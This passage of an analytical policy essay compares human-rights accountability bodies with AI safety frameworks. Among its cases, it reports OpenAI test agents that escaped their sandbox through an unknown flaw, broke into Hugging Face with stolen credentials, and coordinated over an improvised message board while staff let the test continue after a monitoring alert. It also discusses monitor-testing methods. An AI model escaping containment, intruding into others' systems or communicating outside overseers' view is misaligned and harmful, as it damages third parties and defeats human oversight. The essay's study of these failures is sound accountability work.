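Critics of the framework want different things. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours stronger federal rules, says the framework is supposed to stop companies from endangering the public, and "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI, so that people can see and question what it does.

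Thierer's description is formally wrong, because a developer can decline the review and still release its model. But the administration had already improvised restrictions on particular models twice that summer, so a company might reasonably doubt that it could refuse without consequences. Secrecy adds to that doubt, because a company that hasn't read the rules can't tell when officials are exceeding them.

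Security is a good reason to keep part of the framework secret. A test of hacking ability may use software flaws that nobody has patched. Publishing a danger threshold would reveal to foreign governments which capabilities American agencies consider most useful for an attack. If developers knew the test questions in advance, they could train their models to do well on them, and the results would mean little.

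All of this justifies classifying the test questions, and perhaps the scores that trigger a review, but not withholding the whole document. The government could safely disclose which agencies take part, what they do when they find a serious danger, and how a company can challenge their decision. It could also publish a list of the models it has reviewed, at least after their release. Without that list, outsiders can't tell whether a company that agreed to the framework in August ever submitted anything.

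The American framework gives the public too little information to criticise it properly. Even GNI is more open, since it publishes its review procedure and its board's finding on each company.

### What evaluators can do without an invitation

Unlike GNI assessors, AI evaluators can repeat a test, which is a great advantage. A GNI assessor who doubts how Vodafone handled a police demand can't send the company the same demand again. But once a developer has released a model, an evaluator can ask it the same question many times, change the wording, and try the question on a competitor's model. Other researchers can then check the result.

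Outside testing makes rare faults in AI models much easier to find. GNI's assessors see too few cases to catch most rare mistakes, but an evaluator can send a chatbot hundreds of prompts in an afternoon.

Evaluators could also settle much of the argument about unannounced fixes. If they picked 60 of the Belfer study's 154 unanswered findings at random and repeated the tests on the companies' current models, they could estimate, to within about ten percentage points, what share of the 154 problems remained. This wouldn't show exactly how companies had responded, because a problem might have disappeared for reasons unrelated to the report, and some tests would need internal access. It would still be far more informative than searching the companies' websites for announcements.

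Testing a model without its developer's permission carries its own risks. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to independent evaluators, and that company policies often discouraged their work. It recommends a legal safe harbour for good-faith research. Testers who have already downloaded a model's weights have little to fear from its developer, but a company that runs a closed model on its own servers can cut off testers' access.

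An AI evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to examine anything that happens before release or inside the company, as much as a GNI assessor needs a member company's. Only the developer can provide an early version of the model, the records of what its internal agents did, or permission to interview the staff who read those records. The developer also decides whether to fix what the evaluator finds. An outsider can show that a flaw reported in August is still in the public model in October, but not that the same flaw is still in the model the developer uses to write its own code.

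## Who finds out when a promise is broken

A breach inside a company becomes public only if somebody notices it and is willing to talk. In August 2025, leaked documents helped journalists show how an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud. In February 2026, a watchdog compared OpenAI's published policy with its latest release and accused the company of breaking a promise. That July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and the agent turned out to be OpenAI's. No GNI assessor or third-party evaluator was the first to disclose any of these cases.

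### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft, which helped found GNI, forbids customers in its terms of service to use its products for mass surveillance. In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation of the Israeli military's use of those products, as The New Arab recounts, and some Microsoft employees also raised concerns. On May 15 Microsoft (2025) replied that it had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm for further fact-finding. Based on interviews with dozens of employees and a review of documents, it said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service.

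In the same post, which was unsigned according to the AP (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025), Microsoft acknowledged selling AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war. It also acknowledged that its reviews were limited because it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Even so, Microsoft said it believed it had kept its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza.

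Less than three months later, on August 6, the Guardian published a joint investigation with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, in late 2021. It reported that Nadella supported a plan to give the unit a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and that the unit then used Azure to store recordings of millions of calls that Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank made each day. The +972 version, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* (Abraham, 2025), added that the army had used intelligence stored on Microsoft's servers to plan deadly airstrikes.

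On August 15 Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, saying that the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. Some of it concerned the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft had therefore cut off some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not mention Nadella's meeting or the airstrikes.

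The two limits that Microsoft admitted in May don't explain why the first review failed, since the recordings were on Microsoft's own cloud. Microsoft's practice of not looking at what its customers store probably doesn't explain it either, because the second review didn't look at that data. According to Smith, the second review relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, most of which Microsoft must already have had in May.

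The reviewers probably did better the second time because they knew what to look for. It is much easier to tell from billing records whether a particular customer has been storing an enormous amount of data in the Netherlands than whether a company's technology has harmed people in Gaza. Smith thanked the Guardian and said that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy promises to customers. The public statements also fit a less charitable explanation, that the company didn't look very hard until the story was published.

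It is also unclear whether Microsoft broke a promise. Smith wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and has applied this principle everywhere for more than two decades. If the Guardian's account is right, Microsoft failed to follow this principle for years. But Smith mainly discussed whether a customer had complied with Microsoft's terms of service, and sources told the Guardian that Microsoft had accused Unit 8200 of violating them.

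GNI's own checks were unlikely to catch this. Its 2021/2022 assessments covered conduct only up to October 2021, just before the reported meeting, and its report on the 2025 assessments did not include Microsoft. An assessor could examine how carefully Microsoft vetted such a contract, but before the leak GNI's outside members had no reason to nominate this one for review.

Microsoft withdrew services from a government customer, citing its own published principles, after journalists had shown it where to look. The Guardian judged that the decision resulted directly from the newspaper's investigation (reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). The voluntary standard had some effect, but the decision may have done the people on the recordings little good, because Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

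### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors AI companies, used public information to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the framework (Fortune, 2026). The framework says OpenAI won't release such a model without safeguards.

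OpenAI did have safeguards, which it listed as safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to the most advanced capabilities, and enforcement against abusers. But these are mostly aimed at people misusing the model. The Midas Project said that the framework also required protection against the model itself going wrong, for example by deceiving its users, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. It found no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before the release, and argued that releasing the model without them also broke California's new AI law.

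OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, according to a second Fortune (2026) article. It said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for a long time without supervision. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model.

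This reply has some merit. A model that can't pursue a plan for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything, so it would make sense to require the extra safeguards only for models that can. But the clarification came with the release that depended on it, too late for anyone to object beforehand. OpenAI's system card also describes GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". The reply holds only if that ability falls short of long-range autonomy, a term OpenAI gets to define.

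Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and it would be reasonable to interpret safety frameworks the same way. Under that rule, the Midas Project has the stronger argument. But the dispute is over what OpenAI promised, so a reporter can't settle it by investigating the company's actions.

All the Midas Project's evidence came from the framework, danger rating and system card that OpenAI had published, and without them it would have had nothing to compare. OpenAI had also rated the model High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold, and could have avoided the dispute by rating it lower. Watchdogs have to work with what companies publish, but they should give some credit for a cautious rating, or companies will learn to be less cautious.

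### How the Hugging Face breach became known

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and was running them in an environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) explains that the models found a previously unknown flaw in software they could use to install packages, and got online through it. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its production database to get them, using stolen credentials and other unknown flaws.

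Hugging Face caught the intruder and announced the attack on July 16, without knowing whose agent it was. According to Fortune's (2026) chronology, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether its data was safe. On July 19 an internal OpenAI tool flagged unusual activity. On July 20 the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and on July 21 it said so publicly. Security Affairs' *Reuters* describes OpenAI employees reading Hugging Face's blog to learn what their model had been doing.

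OpenAI wrote on July 21 that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the July 19 alert, but Hugging Face had already made its announcement on July 16.

The rest came out over the following ten weeks, partly from OpenAI and partly from others.

| Event | When it happened | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Two employees warned executives about poor monitoring of tests | Months before the agents escaped | The New York Times, September 29 |
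| Agents hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site | From May | Partly from OpenAI in August, then from outside researchers through Reuters, September 16 |
| Staff saw agents going online without permission | Late May | OpenAI's technical report, August |
| A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff let the test continue | June 27 | OpenAI's technical report, August |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | July 8 to 13 | Hugging Face, July 16 |
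| OpenAI found that the agents were its own | July 20 | OpenAI, July 21 |
| Agents used exposed credentials on other companies' services | During this test and others | OpenAI, July 28 |

OpenAI deserves some credit for this list. It admitted responsibility a day after finding the evidence, though this is weak evidence of candour because Hugging Face was already investigating publicly and might soon have traced the attack. The July 28 update is better evidence, since it covered a few accounts on other services whose owners had not announced anything. The August report also contained embarrassing details that outsiders would have struggled to find. But OpenAI was under pressure by then. Fortune (2026) had reported on July 24 that executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding more information, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident.

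The August report is the best evidence on how OpenAI's own checks worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the alert on June 27 led staff to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. An internal team had seen an agent use the board a month earlier. The on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop, and the main attack began 11 days later. The monitoring tool worked, but the people who received the alert made the wrong decision. An audit that checked only whether OpenAI had a monitoring tool would have missed that failure.

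OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these early signals. It did not mention that employees had complained about monitoring before the agents escaped. CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) carried the Reuters report that the agents had begun probing Hugging Face itself nearly two months before the July breach. Researchers outside OpenAI reviewed this activity, which suggests that a determined outsider can reconstruct a good deal of what an agent did when it leaves traces on somebody else's website.

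### The warnings before the breach

The public learned of the employees' complaints from a New York Times report, which Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Two employees had emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

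The Times saw the messages, so there is little doubt that the employees gave the warning and that executives put the schedule first. The claim that OpenAI then added no new security measures rests on the employees' word. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, since staff saw an alert and let the test continue, but it might have shown them more clearly what the agents were doing.

Independent security researchers told the Times that OpenAI had also ignored them at first when they reported bugs that let them read employees' internal messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts immediately on flaws that researchers report. He also said that OpenAI had slowed some of its research while it strengthened security, according to a Chinese summary of the Times report, 杨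 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. Slowing research requires a sacrifice, so that part of the reply counts for more than the rest.

The Washington Post published a similar story two years earlier, in July 2024, which the Sun Journal carried. Citing three anonymous sources, it reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test its models before release. The sources did not describe a clear breach, because OpenAI did test the model and the promise did not specify how long testing should take.

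The Hugging Face attack may not have broken a specific promise either, at least on a literal reading. OpenAI's framework mainly restricts the release of dangerous models and requires safeguards during development only at its highest level of danger, and these agents were taking part in an internal test. People who judge AI companies only by proven breaches could therefore miss one of the most serious AI safety failures so far.

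### Victims and employees

Hugging Face was unusually well placed to expose a failure of AI safety. It had its own security team and logs, and no agreement with OpenAI required it to keep quiet. The Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded had none of these advantages. They couldn't have known that a company was involved, let alone which company's servers held the recordings.

Most broken AI safety commitments would probably be harder to spot than the attack on Hugging Face. If a developer skips a safety test or ignores the result, there is no victim unless the model later hurts somebody. If a company finished a planned two-week test in three days, outsiders would depend on an employee to tell them.

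Employees who leak to journalists take a risk. At Microsoft, about a dozen people lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests over the company's work for the Israeli military. They protested openly, and there's no sign that they leaked the documents, but a colleague considering talking to a journalist would have noticed what happened to them.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They told NPR that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information.

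An outsider can't tell who is right. The two accounts may be compatible, since employees who work closely with outside evaluators will often handle information that the company considers sensitive. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that conduct the company considered normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal, and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in saying so. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, employees who don't know what they can share will tend to share less than they're allowed to, and the public will hear less.

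### How watchdogs pay their bills

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) has had trouble finding a stable institutional home. It moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance in 2024 and has since become independent again. Its telecom index had a gap of four years. It published its platform index in 2022 and not again until 2025, so more than two years passed after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 before a new index recorded the company's decline. RDR's moves may not have caused these delays, but a small group that has to look for hosts and donors has less time to read companies' policies.

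GNI's annual budget in 2016 was well under $1 million, according to the NYU center that left it that year. That would pay for a handful of staff, though GNI's members included some of the richest companies in the world. Members pay for their own assessments, which saves GNI money but leaves it little capacity to investigate for itself if it doubts an assessor's report.

AI watchdogs are funded in several ways, none of which makes them fully independent. METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, Haize Labs took payment from OpenAI, and SaferAI scored G42's safety framework after helping to write it. Government institutes don't need the companies' money, but their budgets depend on ministers who may want those companies to invest in the country.

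Donations can also bias a watchdog against companies. People who give money to AI safety groups are usually worried about AI, and may be more impressed by an alarming report than a reassuring one. This is a reason to check a watchdog's claims against its evidence, as one would a company's, and checking is easier when the watchdog publishes its evidence. For example, who funds the Midas Project hardly matters when judging its charge, because anyone can read the documents the charge is based on.

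AI watchdogs' closest ties to the industry may be through their staff. The three researchers describe their careers in their letter. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, one of the groups that now assess OpenAI from inside, before he joined OpenAI. Wang interned at OpenAI, later led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and then returned to OpenAI. Korbak, who was METR's contact at OpenAI, had come from Anthropic.

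An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason not to annoy it. But such moves also help evaluators, because people who have worked inside a developer know which records exist and which questions to ask. The three researchers don't seem to have become less critical after moving, since they used their letter to ask OpenAI to work more openly with outsiders. But they are hardly typical, because former evaluators who are content to keep quiet don't write open letters.

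Newspapers have exposed more than any of these groups, but they have their own interests. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and the AP licensed part of its archive to OpenAI the same year. Those interests aren't a good reason to dismiss an email that a reporter has seen. A more serious weakness is that newspapers investigate what their readers care about. The Guardian had good reason to spend months on a story about Gaza, but no newspaper will do the same to check whether Naver keeps its promise to test its models every three months.

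### Breaches that nobody sees

Defenders of voluntary frameworks can object that known breaches are a biased sample, because the public hears about failures more often than successes. When a framework works, a company refuses an improper request or delays a dangerous release, and usually nobody hears about it.

The Microsoft case supports this. In its May statement, Microsoft said that after the attacks of October 7, 2023, it gave the Israeli government emergency help in rescuing hostages, approving some requests and refusing others to protect civilians' privacy and other rights. The public didn't know about the refusals, and Microsoft might never have mentioned them if it hadn't been defending itself. It didn't say what it had refused, so the refusals may have been important or trivial. But they are some evidence that its principles had an effect that no list of scandals would record.

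A framework can reduce bad behaviour while increasing the number of cases that become public. Suppose a group of companies faces 100 situations in which they would benefit from behaving badly. Without a framework, they behave badly in 40 of them, and outsiders discover 10% of those cases, or four. With a framework, they behave badly in only 20, but discovery is more likely because a watchdog can compare their conduct with their published policies, and their staff can recognise a violation when they see one. If outsiders discover 30% of the cases, the public will hear about six instead of four.

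The number of known breaches is therefore very weak evidence of how well a framework works. The same problem affects a popular argument against GNI, that journalists and not assessors discover the scandals. If an assessor conducting a confidential review had found a scandal as bad as Unit 8200's recordings, the company might have fixed the problem without the public ever knowing. So journalists would seem to discover everything even if assessors were quite good at their job.

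The details of individual cases are better evidence than the count. Microsoft's first review was meant to find harm of roughly this kind and missed it. At OpenAI, an alert reached the right people and they let the test continue. Both facts are evidence against these checks, even if the same checks have prevented many other breaches. But two cases are too few to show how often such checks fail.

GNI could roughly estimate how many breaches nobody finds, using information it and its assessors already have. Suppose that over several years journalists exposed ten breaches by its members, and assessors independently found eight, including two of the journalists' ten. The journalists would have found a quarter of the breaches that the assessors found. If they also found a quarter of all breaches, there were about 40, and neither group found 24 of them. Biologists estimate fish populations in much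 the same way. GNI's estimate would probably be too low, because assessors often choose cases they have read about in the press, which makes the overlap too large. GNI could partly correct for this by leaving out cases that press reports had prompted.

AI developers have a more reliable option, which is to stage breaches of their own. If a developer secretly plants 40 violations among its agents' activities and its monitors catch 30, they are catching about 75%. If they also caught 15 real violations in the same period, there were probably about 20. The planted violations would have to be as hard to spot as the real ones, so outsiders should design them. METR has already done similar work by attacking the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. The monitors would also need to report what they caught to someone with the authority to stop a test that a release was waiting on.

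## When a government demands what the promise forbids

A company with honest staff and good procedures may still break a promise because a government orders it to, and the digital-rights record has many examples. AI developers had faced few public tests of this kind until early 2026, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two restrictions on how the military could use its models. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from federal business.

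### Yahoo and Shi Tao

In April 2004 Shi Tao, a journalist in the Chinese city of Changsha, used a Yahoo account to send a website in New York his notes on a Communist Party instruction. The instruction told the press how to treat the coming fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Two days later the Beijing State Security Bureau gave Yahoo's Beijing office a written demand for the account's registration details, login records and emails. Yahoo complied. The police detained Shi that November. In 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for leaking state secrets, and he served more than eight.

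Yahoo argued that its local employees had to obey Chinese law and could have gone to prison themselves. Its general counsel told Congress in 2006 that the company hadn't known what the investigation was about. The next year the Dui Hua Foundation, which works on behalf of Chinese prisoners, published the demand, which mentioned a suspected leak of state secrets. Prosecutors often used that charge against dissidents, so Yahoo had some warning. At a second hearing, in November 2007, Yahoo's chief executive, Jerry Yang, apologised to Shi's mother, and a week later the company settled a lawsuit over Shi and another jailed user.

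GNI's procedures might have slowed Yahoo down, but they probably wouldn't have saved Shi. The demand was in writing and named the account, and Yahoo's staff had no realistic way to contest it. The decision that mattered came earlier, when Yahoo set up its Chinese service in a way that let the police demand records from people they could arrest. Yahoo seems to have learned from this. A few years later, before launching Vietnamese-language services, it assessed the human rights risks and decided to run the services from Singapore.

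### Secret surveillance orders in the United States

Yahoo behaved differently at home. In November 2007 the US government ordered it to hand over the communications of foreign intelligence targets without individual warrants, under a temporary law Congress had passed that August. Yahoo refused, arguing that the orders violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, ruled against Yahoo in April 2008. Yahoo appealed, and the government asked the court to fine it at least $250,000 a day until it complied. Yahoo began to comply in May and lost the appeal in August.

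Yahoo got no public credit for resisting. The appeal court released a redacted opinion in January 2009 that didn't name the company, and most of the record stayed secret until 2014. Yahoo also seems to have fought alone. According to slides Edward Snowden leaked, Microsoft had been supplying data to the same surveillance programme since September 2007. So Yahoo's resistance can't have depended on public praise or support from rivals. Congress had harshly criticised it over Shi Tao the same month the orders arrived, which may have made it keener to fight, but that is a guess.

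Yahoo helped launch GNI two months after losing the appeal, but it couldn't tell its new partners about the case. EFF later left GNI over this kind of secrecy.

In 2015 Yahoo apparently gave in to another secret demand without going to court. Reuters reported the following year that Yahoo had built software to search all its customers' incoming email for something US intelligence officials wanted. According to people who knew about the decision, executives complied partly because they expected to lose a court challenge. Yahoo called the report misleading. If the report is right, Yahoo complied as a GNI member even though it had resisted an earlier demand before GNI existed, and its defeat in 2008 was probably one reason a second challenge looked hopeless.

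Most demands never lead to a lawsuit. *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice* (Ross 2026), an account of a GNI discussion, describes companies interpreting requests narrowly, asking officials what they need and why, and sometimes arguing with them about the law. Even when no gag order applies, officials have threatened to prosecute companies for obstruction of justice if they tell a user about a demand. Some governments use direct access, an arrangement that lets them tap a company's data without asking for it. The company then has no demand to refuse, and it may not know whose messages the government is reading.

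### The Navalny app

Russia held parliamentary elections over three days in September 2021. The opposition leader Alexei Navalny was in prison, and his team used a smartphone app to tell voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. A Russian court had declared his organisations extremist that June, and the state internet regulator told Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. Neither company did so for several weeks, but both removed it on September 17, the first day of voting.

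The Washington Post later reported that agents of the FSB, the Russian security service, had meanwhile gone to the home of Google's most senior executive in Moscow and given her 24 hours to get the app taken down or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under a false name, but the agents turned up there too. The paper also reported that Apple's main representative in Moscow had a similar experience. The ruling party kept its two-thirds majority, and nobody can say how many seats the app would have changed.

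Google was a founding member of GNI and Apple had not joined, so the case is a rough test of what membership changes. The government made the same demand of both companies in the same week, and both complied on the same day, so membership made no visible difference.

One pair of companies can't prove much, though. Suppose companies outside GNI give way to such threats 90% of the time and members only 60% of the time. If the two decisions were independent, both companies would still give way in 54% of cases like this one, so the result is weak evidence even against a large effect. The threat was also about as severe as any a company can face. No sensible framework would require Google to let an employee go to prison for an app, and GNI's good-faith standard would surely excuse Google for giving way. If membership helps, it is more likely to help with ordinary police requests that lack the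 right signature, and the Navalny case doesn't test that.

### When companies hold out

Two more cases help separate a company's character from its circumstances. In February 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. Apple publicly refused, and Google, Microsoft and Facebook supported it in court. The FBI dropped the case in March after finding another way into the phone. Apple had far more money and public support than most companies, but it also had both in 2021, when it gave in to Russia.

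Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft stopped processing the Hong Kong authorities' requests for user data in July 2020, within a few days of China imposing a national security law on the city. Google later disclosed that it had met a few requests that year and said none of them concerned national security.

| Case | Main threat | Secret? | Realistic chance in court? | Did rivals refuse too? | Result |
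|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, China, 2004 | Prison for local staff | Yes | No | No | Complied |
| Yahoo, US, 2007–08 | Large daily fines | Yes | Yes | No | Fought, lost, complied |
| Apple, US, 2016 | Penalties for contempt of court | No | Yes | They backed it in court | Fought until the FBI withdrew |
| Four platforms, Hong Kong, 2020 | Fines or prison for local staff | No | Doubtful | Yes | Mostly refused |
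| Google and Apple, Russia, 2021 | Prison for local staff | Threats were | No | No | Complied |

Every company here has had staff and assets within reach of the state pressing it, so reach alone doesn't decide the outcome. What seems to matter most is whether the state can quickly imprison someone and whether a court might rule for the company. Access to such a court gives the company time and usually means it risks money rather than an employee's freedom. But governments that threaten to jail a company's staff also tend to control their courts, so five cases aren't enough to tell which of the two conditions affects the outcome.

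Yahoo fought in 2007 despite the secrecy, but the secrecy kept others from helping. In Russia, secrecy let the FSB make a threat that would have looked terrible in public. Hong Kong is the only case in the table where rivals refused the same demand together, and the only one where companies mostly kept refusing despite a risk of prison for their staff. This is encouraging for GNI because Facebook, Google and Microsoft were all members. But Twitter was not, and the Hong Kong police don't seem to have threatened a particular employee.

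These conditions make resistance easier but don't guarantee it. Yahoo could have gone to court in 2015, as it did in 2007, but apparently didn't.

### The uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details the relationship. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had looser terms than ordinary customers and could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would choose a target and strike it by itself. Both restrictions were in place when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

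That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

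Anthropic set these restrictions as terms for a customer, not as part of its safety framework for severe risks. They are more like Microsoft's ban on using its cloud for mass surveillance than the Seoul promise not to release a model that is too dangerous. Still, no law required Anthropic to impose them, and it defended them publicly when dropping them would have done the company much less harm.

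On February 24, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would let him exclude it from Pentagon contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods essential to national defence, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. On February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

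### The measures against Anthropic

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company wasn't helpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Within a week the Treasury, the State Department, the health department and many other agencies had begun to drop Claude.

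Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. He relied on two laws, one from 2010 and a broader one from 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation before a planned stock market listing.

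The government later claimed less than Hegseth had announced. Justice Department lawyers told the California court that the measures would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note from the law firm Wiley. They also said that, under the 2010 law, a contractor could still use Claude as a general tool to write software for a military system. These concessions helped, but a cautious contractor might already have cancelled its Claude subscription.

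### The government's argument

The government first argues that Anthropic, which nobody elected, shouldn't decide how the military operates, because elected leaders command the armed forces and Congress and the courts determine what those forces may lawfully do. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations. The Pentagon also said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell says that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department doesn't want weapons that operate without human involvement. On this account, the restrictions would only give a supplier a say in borderline cases.

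Borderline cases would certainly arise. Suppose military analysts use Claude to search for a foreign spy in records that include thousands of Americans. Anthropic might call that mass surveillance, while the Pentagon might call it counter-intelligence. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation can't reasonably wait for a supplier's approval.

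The second argument is about reliability. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles that Anthropic has written. Nobody can fully predict what a model trained this way will refuse to do, and a refusal in combat could get soldiers killed. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this made officials doubt whether the company would let its software keep working.

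The government's lawyers added that the government couldn't trust a supplier that had become increasingly hostile in the press. At a hearing in May, two appeal judges suggested that this lack of trust, together with the unpredictability of AI, might be enough (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a more moderate case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier the military depends on creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

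The argument about who decides is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but not for the Treasury to stop using Claude, or for a company that sells boots to the army to stop using it for bookkeeping. Anthropic had offered to make the Pentagon's switch easy.

The evidence behind the argument about reliability is weaker than it sounds. In one of the refusals, in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Before the government acted, Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to the use its executive had asked about. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, and it can't alter or switch off a model after delivering it. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Still, testing can't cover everything that might happen in a war, so a reasonable official could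 worry about a refusal at the wrong moment.

Officials didn't always act as though they thought Anthropic was a risk. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". Hegseth had also threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national defence a few days before he declared it a risk. This suggests the designation was at least partly meant to force Anthropic to sign.

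### What rival developers agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. xAI had already accepted the "all lawful uses" standard. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI said that its contract allowed all lawful purposes but excluded mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The contract did so partly by citing existing laws and Pentagon policies. After critics objected that this might prohibit only what was already illegal, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance of Americans. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract, but his complaint points to a real difference between safeguards that depend on government rules and those a company writes itself.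 If Congress or the Pentagon relaxes a rule, only the first kind weakens with it.

Anthropic had more support in court. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting it, and four technology trade associations did too, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. These briefs may have helped Anthropic's lawyers, but the Pentagon still had other suppliers. If OpenAI and xAI had also refused to drop the two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to force a company to drop them. Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on such a refusal, but each could have refused on its own.

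### Two courts, two laws

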